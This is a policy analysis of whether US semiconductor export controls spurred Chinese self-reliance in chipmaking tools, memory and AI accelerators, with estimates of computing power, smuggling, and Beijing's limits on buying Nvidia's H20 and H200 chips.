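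Shivakumar and colleagues make the same argument about the whole industry. They say Beijing pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips and tools, with disappointing results, and that customers cooperated only when they feared losing foreign supply. In the later *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

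One objection is that Beijing still orders foundries to use Chinese tools. Triolo says officials usually reject proposals for new production lines with less than half Chinese equipment, which they would hardly need to do if foundries preferred Chinese tools. He thinks that by 2028 new factories could run with half Chinese tools even without state support, but they might not choose to. The orders may be a response to the controls. If so, the controls still caused some of the switching, but through the state.

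The controls also deprived Chinese toolmakers of components and expert advice that American companies could generally sell them until October 2022. Allen thinks this loss may be one reason the toolmakers' R&D grew more slowly afterwards. He accepts that the controls made China want its own tools more, but says motivation alone is not enough to build them.

### Naura, AMEC and the market for tools

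Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market is the best evidence for the switching argument. Shivakumar and colleagues put it at only about 10–15% before the controls, despite state support since 2014, then at 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Their figure for etching and film deposition is 40%. A rise of ten percentage points in a year is large for an industry where foundries can take a long time to approve a new machine.

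The earlier part of the rise is less certain. For 2023, Allen calculated a share of 9.6% and Bernstein estimated 15%. A jump from either figure to 25% by 2024 would be implausibly large, so the sources probably count different things.

Some of the latest rise in Chinese toolmakers' market share could also come from foreign toolmakers selling less. In 2024 the heads of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM predicted that Chinese foundries, which had been stockpiling foreign machines, would soon buy fewer. The House Select Committee on the CCP, in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), found that China spent $38 billion on major foreign toolmakers' products and services in 2024. If that was 75% of the market, Chinese toolmakers sold about $12.7 billion. To reach a 35% share the next year, they would have had to sell 61% more if foreign sales held steady, but only 28% more if foreign sales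 fell to $30 billion. However, Chinese spending on chip equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025, according to The Cipher Brief, so the market was probably not shrinking then.

Naura says foundries have installed 3,000 of its etching chambers, the sealed units in which a machine processes wafers. AMEC had more than 5,000 installed at the end of 2024. Naura reportedly also supplies 60% of the furnaces for two heating steps on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. Both companies had large state backing before October 2022. Naura received $1.3 billion in 2021 alone, and the Big Fund invested in AMEC in 2015.

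Shivakumar and colleagues think the gains were probably at older nodes, where Chinese foundries can mostly still buy American tools. If so, lost access to American tools does not fully explain the gains. Foundries may also have feared future bans, followed official orders, or found that Chinese tools had become good enough for the price. Of these three motives, only the fear of bans is a direct effect of US policy.

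American toolmakers have lost potential business in China, but their sales there have not collapsed. Several told CSIS that Chinese customers were redesigning to avoid their products, and that their sales there were still growing but would otherwise have grown much faster. Allen estimates that the three largest American toolmakers' equipment sales to China were 1.6 times US exports there in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024, because the companies increasingly shipped from factories in other countries. Applied to the Congressional Research Service's export figures, these ratios imply that sales rose from about $11 billion to about $13 billion while direct exports fell by more than a third.

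TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* goes further, suggesting that Chinese companies have overcome key dependences on foreign technology. Its evidence is Morgan Stanley data on stock market listings, reported by the *South China Morning Post*. The bank classified 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the 2026 listings was working on a technology for which China depends on foreigners, compared with fewer than one in ten in 2022. Nineteen of the 21 such companies in 2026 were closely tied to chips. These figures show that investors and officials are funding work on these technologies, but not that any of the companies has ended China's dependence.

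### Lithography

Lithography fits the switching argument less well. For deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the main reason is that ASML kept selling them. The House committee reports that China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026) that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024. These are the best DUV machines, and they project the image through a layer of water to sharpen it. Because foundries could buy so many machines from ASML, they had little need to help a Chinese supplier catch up.

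The Made in China 2025 roadmap called for a Chinese immersion machine before 2025. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was due to finish one for 28-nanometre chips in late 2022, but SMIC did not receive the first machine until the summer of 2025, according to Triolo. In early 2026 SMIC was still testing an immersion machine from a newer company, Yuliangsheng. Triolo thinks mass production could begin in the second half of 2027.

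The availability of foreign machines cannot explain the slow progress on EUV, because any Chinese company that built a working EUV machine would have had guaranteed customers since 2019. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not made working chips. Shivakumar and colleagues write that Chinese scientists have "reportedly developed" this machine, which could overstate their progress.

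An EUV machine needs more than a light source. Almost every material absorbs EUV, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses. In the usual design, a laser makes the light by vaporising droplets of tin, and the debris can spoil the mirrors. A foundry also needs light-sensitive coatings suited to EUV and nearly flawless masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. Triolo finds no Chinese supplier with a proven machine for writing the most advanced EUV masks. The leading suppliers are IMS, which Intel owns, and NuFlare of Japan.

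Some people in the industry told Triolo that engineers have had a complete EUV prototype since about 2024, and that Huawei's network could make small numbers of chips below 5 nanometres by 2027. Sceptics reply that nobody has published evidence of even a stable light source. Triolo says Huawei's current plans are most consistent with EUV not being ready for production by 2030.

Chinese toolmakers have done best in etching and deposition, where foreign tools were partly restricted, and worst in EUV, where China could buy nothing. This supports Andrea and Mauro Gilli's view that the most complex technologies are too hard to copy quickly, even for a country with plenty of money and a strong motive. The ban may still have stimulated China's domestic EUV project. Without it, Chinese foundries would presumably have bought ASML's machines, and the project might have had much less money and fewer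 engineers.

### SMIC's advanced chips

SMIC has sold 7-nanometre chips since 2022 and makes them with imported DUV machines. Triolo reports that SMIC's two advanced factories in Shanghai have enough ASML machines for about 70,000 wafers a month. He thinks capacity could approach 100,000 by the end of 2026 with help from Huawei and another foundry, Hua Hong. The House committee notes that Huali Microelectronics is preparing its own 7-nanometre line in Shanghai and is not on the US Entity List.

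The supply of lithography machines is probably not the immediate limit. According to the American Enterprise Institute, an immersion machine running without a break could expose at least 2.4 million wafers a year, so the 90 bought in 2024 could make about 216 million exposures. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, a dozen or so of which have to be repeated two to four times. At roughly 100 exposures per wafer, those 90 machines could in theory process about 2.2 million wafers a year, more than twice SMIC's reported advanced capacity. Actual output would be lower, because no machine runs without a break and many of these probably went to factories making memory or older chips, but even half that output would let SMIC expand considerably.

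Low yields waste much of this capacity. The institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and that as few as 20% of the chips work. Triolo gives inconsistent figures for advanced chips. He cites an estimate that 100,000 wafers with 30 good AI chips on each would yield three million chips, but later says that SMIC reportedly gets fewer than ten good Huawei Ascend chips from a wafer with room for about sixty. At that rate, 100,000 wafers would yield fewer than a million good chips.

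It is also uncertain whether SMIC makes 5-nanometre chips in quantity. An industry website reported in December 2025 that it did. Triolo heard rumours that TSMC had made the chips in question for a Chinese front company, and in early 2026 he knew of no examination of a finished product that settled the matter. The House committee says that China cannot make such chips at scale.

SMIC's existing machines still need foreign parts and expertise. The machines require specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site. The House committee cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese factories have also upgraded older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers. Both the committee and the institute want Washington and its allies to stop the servicing, so they have reason to emphasise the dependence. But a ban would severely test China's progress, because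 some of its most productive machines might stop working without servicing, long before Chinese companies could replace them.

### Huawei as organiser

Huawei has become a second centre of Chinese chipmaking. Triolo describes a network of about two thousand companies around it, along with some thirty organisations working on advanced lithography. SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by the Shenzhen government, is meant to supply much of the equipment. Pengxinwei, a foundry in the same city, tests it. Huawei and its partners are building two factories in Shenzhen and one in Dongguan, partly equipped with ASML machines shipped in 2023 and 2024. Triolo expects them to struggle through 2026 to reach commercial yields even at 14 nanometres, where SMIC is well ahead.

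Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is said to have promised Xi Jinping that China would be about 70% self-sufficient in chips by 2028. Triolo traces the claim to an unofficial summary that circulated after a February 2025 meeting. The *People's Daily* published a much narrower remark by Ren that did not include the number, so it is best not to treat 70% as an official target.

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang and China's main planning agency back Huawei, but the industry ministry, which oversees the Big Fund, worries that Huawei has too much influence. SMIC has given in to official pressure to reserve most of its advanced capacity for Huawei's chips, while companies in Huawei's network hire engineers away from the rest of the industry. At a trade fair in October 2025, a Shenzhen official raised hopes of a breakthrough from SiCarrier, but the company then disappointed the industry. A critic accused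 SiCarrier and the city of talking up the company's future share price, and the censors left the accusation online.

Jeffrey Taliaferro's theory helps explain how Beijing could get so many organisations working on one problem. But the rivalry between agencies and the city's financial stake in SiCarrier look more like ordinary domestic politics. They can also reduce output in ways that spending figures don't measure. If Huawei's plants take engineers from SMIC before those plants can make good chips, China could spend more and for a while produce less.

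### Memory and CXMT's boom

Two Chinese memory makers are a closer comparison than chips and solar cells. In 2022, the United States cut off YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage, from American tools and repairs. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, could buy American tools for at least two more years. Triolo says CXMT lost this access in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service wrote in September 2025 that CXMT could still buy the tools, which may have been true for its less advanced production lines.

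Allen says the controls on YMTC set back Chinese flash memory in the short run. According to Triolo, YMTC has since built a production line entirely from Chinese tools, and it is reportedly planning to equip a whole factory the same way. CXMT, which faced looser controls, had two more years to expand with foreign machines. The strict controls seem to have helped Chinese toolmakers more than the looser ones did, while the looser ones seem to have been better for the chipmaker. But the two companies' products differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

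CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), 613% more than a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Its chief executive attributed the growth to new capacity, better use of its factories, and higher prices during a worldwide memory shortage.

CXMT's revenue grew mainly because memory prices rose. World DRAM revenue rose by 369% over the year, but shipments, measured in bits, rose by only about 4%, according to the market researcher Counterpoint (reported by Park, 2026, in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%*). If both figures cover the same year, the average price rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level (4.69 divided by 1.04). CXMT's revenue rose to 7.13 times its earlier level, so if its prices moved with the average, it shipped roughly 60% more memory than a year before.

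This estimate is rough. The 4% may be growth since the previous quarter. If world shipments grew by 20% over the year, CXMT's would have grown by about 80%. If CXMT's prices rose faster than the average, its volume grew by less. Either way, CXMT gained market share, going from 5% to 9% of world DRAM revenue in a year. But its share had been 10% the quarter before, and Counterpoint expects it to fall further as Samsung and SK Hynix sell more of the latest high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

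HBM is the weakest part of China's memory industry. The House committee says CXMT has not reached mass production of it, which leaves China with virtually no domestic supply. Triolo expects CXMT to make mainly older generations at first, along with a little HBM3. He warns that many forecasts are based on how many wafers a company can process, without accounting for how many stacks fail in assembly and testing. Geopolitical Monitor reports that CXMT is developing HBM3 and its successor with lithography machines limited to about 19 nanometres, and that its progress may stall as the tool controls tighten.

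CXMT now has far more money to spend. It expected a net profit of 131 to 132.5 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier (Li 2026, *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit*). That is more than a third of the capital of the Big Fund's third phase. The profit comes from a memory shortage that AI data centres caused, but as long as the controls keep CXMT from buying American tools for its advanced lines, much of its spending on expansion will go to Naura, AMEC and other Chinese toolmakers.

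## AI accelerators, computing power and models

The shortage of Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many AI accelerators Chinese companies can make. But China's computing power also depends on the foreign chips its companies buy, rent and smuggle. The quality of its AI models depends partly on how well its engineers use the computing power they have. The controls could therefore lower China's total computing power without harming its models much.

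### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimated in September that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It estimated that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, which are much more powerful. Epoch AI compares the two companies' output by calculating how many H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, would have the same total processing performance. By this measure, Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output will therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

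Other estimates are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even if it makes two million chips. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce 1–2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States.

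The newest Ascend, the 950, has about half the calculating speed of an H100. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 on paper, and Nvidia's more mature software probably widens the gap in practice. But if a 950 with fast memory costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a B300 offers only 3.4 times as much calculating speed per dollar and no more memory speed per dollar. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate answers for users, so the Ascend may be reasonable value for that work.

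Much of Huawei's output still depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips by the memory they use. The last column below counts each 950 as half an H100 and assigns the rest of Epoch AI's total to the older 910C, which contains more silicon.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 375,000 |
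| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 345,000 |

On these figures, about 44% of the computing power Huawei makes in 2026 relies on foreign HBM. Some of the processors are foreign too. Engineers who took apart a 910C found processor dies made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung or SK Hynix.

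Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 ban, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The memory controls had therefore hardly begun to limit production in 2025, so that year's growth in Ascend production was a poor guide to what Huawei could make under them. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make only the 240,000 chips in the table's second row, plus the 950PRs that don't use HBM.

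Huawei has designed its chips and systems to cope with the shortage. It gave the 950PR slower memory and built it for the first stage of answering a prompt, when the chip processes the user's text and memory speed matters less. It made the 950's dies smaller than the 910C's, probably because defects at SMIC ruin too many large ones. It also connects more chips than Nvidia does, with up to 8,192 in a system due in late 2026, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well such a large system works because Huawei has not published the necessary network measurements.

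### Market share in China

Huawei has come close to Nvidia in the number of AI chips sold in China. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026 from the market research firm IDC. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

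These five Chinese suppliers together hold 47% of the market, and smaller ones probably take the Chinese share past half. In July, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) had already put it above half. According to the news site Forkast, Bernstein had expected Chinese chips to grow from 17% of the market in 2023 to 55% by 2027, so the switch to domestic chips is at least on schedule. Huawei is behind the forecast Forkast gives for it, which was about half the market.

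According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Xu Zhijun, the Huawei chairman who thanked the United States for its restrictions, said at the end of September that Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China, although Huawei admitted that figures for Nvidia were hard to collect. IDC's numbers contradict his claim for the first half of the year, but he could be right about the third quarter.

Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips compared with the first half of 2025, and Huawei's rose by at most about 270,000, so Huawei replaced at most about half of the missing Nvidia chips, counted in units. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that IDC does not say which Nvidia chips it counted, or even whether it included the B200 and B300. Without that information, the unit counts cannot be converted into computing power. If all 678,000 Nvidia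 chips were H20s, which have about 15% of an H100's computing power, they would equal roughly 100,000 H100s, and Huawei would have sold more than three times as much computing power as Nvidia. If all were B300s, they would equal 2.3 million H100s, and Nvidia would have sold about seven times as much as Huawei.

China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) attributes the fall in Nvidia's share to both US restrictions and Chinese policy. Beijing promotes local chips and makes Chinese companies ask permission to import even the Nvidia chips that US rules allow.

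### Smuggled and rented chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total computing power that agree closely. One analyst added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and the use of Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who had not seen that number estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need for their work, and got 2.8 million. The second analyst admits to a good deal of guesswork and says the errors might have cancelled out.

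Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, is located in China and 72% in the United States. The gap between the two countries' largest sites is even wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and concludes that smuggled and rented chips together probably account for almost half of the total.

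Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the value for 2026 at at least about $11 billion across several countries, and say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Two countries' customs records rarely match exactly. This category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues argue that the average price per server, $350,000 to $450,000, is too high for anything but AI machines.

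Legal imports of good chips have been tiny by comparison. On paper the rules became much looser in January 2026. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the change reduced the performance gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best it could sell to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. A House committee counted nearly 900,000 AI chips that US officials approved for sale to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline that CFR lists. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200s have actually arrived. Megaspeed, a single company in Singapore that rents Nvidia chips to Alibaba and others, imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. (US officials suspect that some of these went on to China. Megaspeed denies it, and Nvidia says it has since located substantially all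 of them.)

Chip smuggling and rental make it harder to test whether the controls backfired. A Chinese lab that trains a good model on rented or smuggled Nvidia chips appears to have overcome the controls through self-reliance, but it has evaded them. It also has less reason to buy Huawei's chips, report faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. Foundries helped improve Chinese chipmaking tools in this way. The record since 2022 therefore shows how China responded to leaky controls. Tighter controls might have done more to hurt its AI companies and help its chipmakers.

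The second effect on Huawei's output has probably been small so far, because the supply of memory, not demand, limits how many Ascend chips it can make. The effect may matter more for software. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could help improve Huawei's programming tools by using them heavily and exposing their weaknesses, as American labs did with Nvidia's, but it finds that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

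Washington closed one of these routes with the remote-access rule of November 2026. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Chinese model developers have indicated that they will adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster, according to a brokerage report cited in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*, and shares in several Ascend suppliers rose by their daily limit. The market-demand explanation predicts this response, but the rule is less than three weeks old, and investors cannot relieve the memory shortage. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement against rental and smuggling, along with an end to H200 sales, would raise the American lead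 in computing power in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times, which amounts to halving what Chinese companies can use.

### Worldwide demand and the net effect

Chip sales boomed almost everywhere in these years. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. China's chip exports nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, according to Jiang's (2026) *Global AI boom sees China's chip exports nearly double in first half*. US limits on China's purchases do not easily explain higher sales to foreigners, so much of the Chinese industry's growth would probably have happened without the controls.

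The AI boom could also account for Huawei's growth. CFR puts Huawei's computing output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026, so Huawei grew more slowly than Nvidia, which benefited from the same boom without the same restrictions. But the boom cannot explain why Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44% while its worldwide output rose. Something specific to China caused that drop, and the candidates are the US controls and Beijing's own restrictions on buying Nvidia chips.

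This rough estimate of the controls' net effect on the computing power China adds in 2026 uses generous assumptions about domestic production. If every non-Nvidia accelerator in IDC's figures was Chinese, and smaller suppliers' chips are as powerful as Huawei's, Chinese output for the year is about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. The estimate of lost imports starts from Jensen Huang's statement that the controls forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. At Epoch AI's price of about $40,000 each, that sum would buy 1.25 million B300s, or 4.3 million H100-equivalents. The estimate also assumes that Chinese makers would have kept their 2023 market share of 17% without the controls, and that the $11 billion of diverted goods were all B300s.

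| China's additions in 2026 | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chinese chips with the controls | 2.1 |
| Chinese chips without them | 0.9 |
| **Induced home production** | **1.2** |
| Nvidia chips without the controls | 4.3 |
| Nvidia chips with them (diverted chips and licensed H200s) | 1.0 |
| **Foreign supply lost** | **3.3** |
| **Net effect** | **−2.1** |

Whether the net effect is positive or negative depends mostly on Huang's $50 billion figure, which he had a motive to exaggerate. The effect would be close to zero if Chinese companies would have spent only about $30 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, and positive if they would have spent less. The table leaves out rented chips and weaker legal ones such as the H20, and counting them would raise this break-even point somewhat. But $30 billion would buy only about 11% of the computing power that Nvidia is making this year, and the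 world's second-largest economy would quite likely have wanted more. The table also counts Ascends that contain Korean memory as Chinese. The controls have therefore probably increased the number of accelerators China makes while reducing the computing power it gains in 2026, though the evidence for the increase is firmer.

### How far Chinese models trail

By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the gap in test scores at only 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023, according to the website *US vs China*. Such scores can understate the gap, because once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer measure how much better they are.

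Even so, the narrowing is awkward for supporters of the controls. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told TIME that computing power is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". If so, a country with a small fraction of American computing power should have fallen further behind after 2022. Chinese developers have made up for the shortfall partly by using their chips more efficiently, and partly by training on foreign chips and learning from American models.

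DeepSeek's early models relied on both efficiency and foreign chips. V3 and R1, which made the company famous at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, used the H800, a chip that Nvidia had legally sold in China until October 2023. These models showed that Chinese engineers could get a great deal out of limited hardware, but the company's next attempt suggested that China could not yet manage without American chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

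Chinese chips have since become more useful for running models. DeepSeek has released the weights (trained parameters) of its V4-Pro model, and a widely used open-source program can now run it on several kinds of Ascend system, according to Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. Training models on Chinese chips is still harder. Li's July headline was that Nvidia "still rules" training at the frontier, and the brokerage that Yicai Global cites calls training a major challenge for Chinese hardware. Moonshot AI, which makes the popular Kimi models, rents restricted Nvidia servers inside China, according to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites and Moonshot disputes.

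Some of the performance of Chinese models may also come from distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the stronger model is American, the new model depends on American computing power even if its developer uses Chinese chips. Tao cites a CNBC report that efforts to limit distillation, together with tighter access to Nvidia chips, could widen the gap between leading Chinese and American models through 2027. It is hard to measure how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation, since they have little reason to disclose it.

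### Open models as a response to the controls

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run and modify the models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) argues that US controls encouraged this. A company that fears losing access to foreign chips and services has more use for a model it can adapt to whatever hardware it has.

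Jin and colleagues counted how often developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, copied, or "forked", projects related to language models. Around major US policy events, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to computing power. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and running them on small devices.

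Forks rose much more among Chinese projects than American ones, but the Chinese rise was small in absolute terms, at about one extra fork per project every seven weeks. It could also have other causes. Chinese companies released many more open models after 2022, which gave Chinese developers more to copy, and any release that happened to come near a US rule would add to the apparent effect. Comparing Chinese projects with American ones does not remove this problem. Jin and colleagues call their results only "consistent with" an effect of the controls.

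The timing of Chinese policy also casts doubt on whether the chip controls led Chinese developers to release open models. Beijing was already promoting open and collaborative innovation in 2015, and open-source communities appeared in the Five-Year Plan of March 2021, a year and a half before the controls. A latecomer also has ordinary commercial reasons to give its model away, since customers who would not pay for a lesser-known product may try it for free. The shift towards efficiency is easier to attribute to the controls, because they made computing power scarce, but developers everywhere wanted cheaper models in those years.

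Openness makes Chinese models harder to contain, because Washington can limit the chips used to train new models but can do little about copies of those already released. Jin and colleagues find that American and Chinese scientists use Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, and that researchers at American companies cite them too, although the models are almost absent from US patents.

Chinese companies have good models but do not yet earn much from them. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. A shortage of chips could be one reason, because a company needs computing power for every answer it sells, but low prices and free models would also keep income down. Demand is not obviously lacking, since more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026.

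Chinese analysts now talk less about catching up at the frontier than about making AI cheap and widely available. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms expert, told Tao in the state-run *Global Times* that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. The newspaper has little reason to advertise a Chinese weakness. But Xiang also said that China could match or beat the United States in affordable models.

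## What China did when the United States offered chips again

China's shortage of computing power is partly Beijing's own choice. Washington has twice reopened sales of Nvidia chips that it had barred, first the H20 and then the much stronger H200. Both times, Chinese officials restricted what their own companies could buy. If US controls alone had driven China's push for self-reliance, that push should have weakened once the chips were for sale again.

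### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes as a bargaining chip in the tariff dispute. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month. In July it announced that Washington would grant licences, and Washington granted them in August, after Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue.

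By then Beijing had started to discourage buyers. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had functions for tracking it or shutting it off remotely. Nvidia said it did not. The suspicion had some basis, because members of Congress had proposed a law requiring location checks in exported chips. Over the following weeks officials asked companies to justify their H20 orders and advised against using the chip for government work.

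Beijing went further in the autumn. The market regulator accused Nvidia of breaking competition law, and the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules. Customs officers stepped up checks for Nvidia chips at major ports. In November, Beijing ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

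In the quarter ending in late October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s, roughly 1% of what it had sold in the quarter before the ban took hold. Official pressure may not explain the whole drop, because the H20 was an old, slow chip by then. Chinese companies also avoided the RTX 6000D because they thought it cost too much for its performance (Kwon, 2026, *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*).

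### The H200 in 2026

The second offer was much better. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, but Nvidia had to bring it through the United States first so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

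In mid-July 2026, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing had kept Chinese companies from buying them for the first half of the year.

Beijing began to relent that same month. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek learned that they could buy limited numbers of H200 chips if they explained why Chinese chips would not do, according to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026). Officials wanted the companies to use the H200 for training models and to prefer Chinese chips for inference, which means running trained models. In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers, Deccan Chronicle's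 *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports.

Many of the chips seem to have got as far as Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who put the number there at about 600,000 in early November.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Approved by US officials for sale to China in six months (all AI chips) | Nearly 900,000 |
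| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 |
| Reported ceiling on Beijing's import approvals | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Delivered to China, by Grunewald's estimate | About 40,000 |

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. Late in 2025 a server with eight H200s cost roughly 2 million yuan in China, or about $37,500 per chip including the rest of the machine. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 64,000 chips, and 600,000 chips would cost more than $22 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted the waiting chips as sales, or the two people may have exaggerated.

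On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres in the quarter.

### What the refusal cost

Refusing chips is better evidence of determination than continuing to spend money already committed, because refusing requires a new decision and brings an immediate loss.

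An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 600,000 of them would supply more than two-thirds of the computing power of all the accelerators Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Most are probably idle because Hong Kong cannot power them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Even if the Hong Kong figure is far too high, the gap between nearly 900,000 US approvals and a Chinese ceiling of under 200,000 implies that China is giving up a similar amount of computing power.

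Beijing itself turned away perhaps a fifth of the roughly 3.3 million H100-equivalents of foreign supply that China is estimated to have lost to the controls in 2026. That share is still an effect of the controls if Beijing refused the chips because earlier restrictions had made it distrust American suppliers. But if it would have limited Nvidia's sales anyway, the estimate is too high, because China would have imported fewer chips even without the controls.

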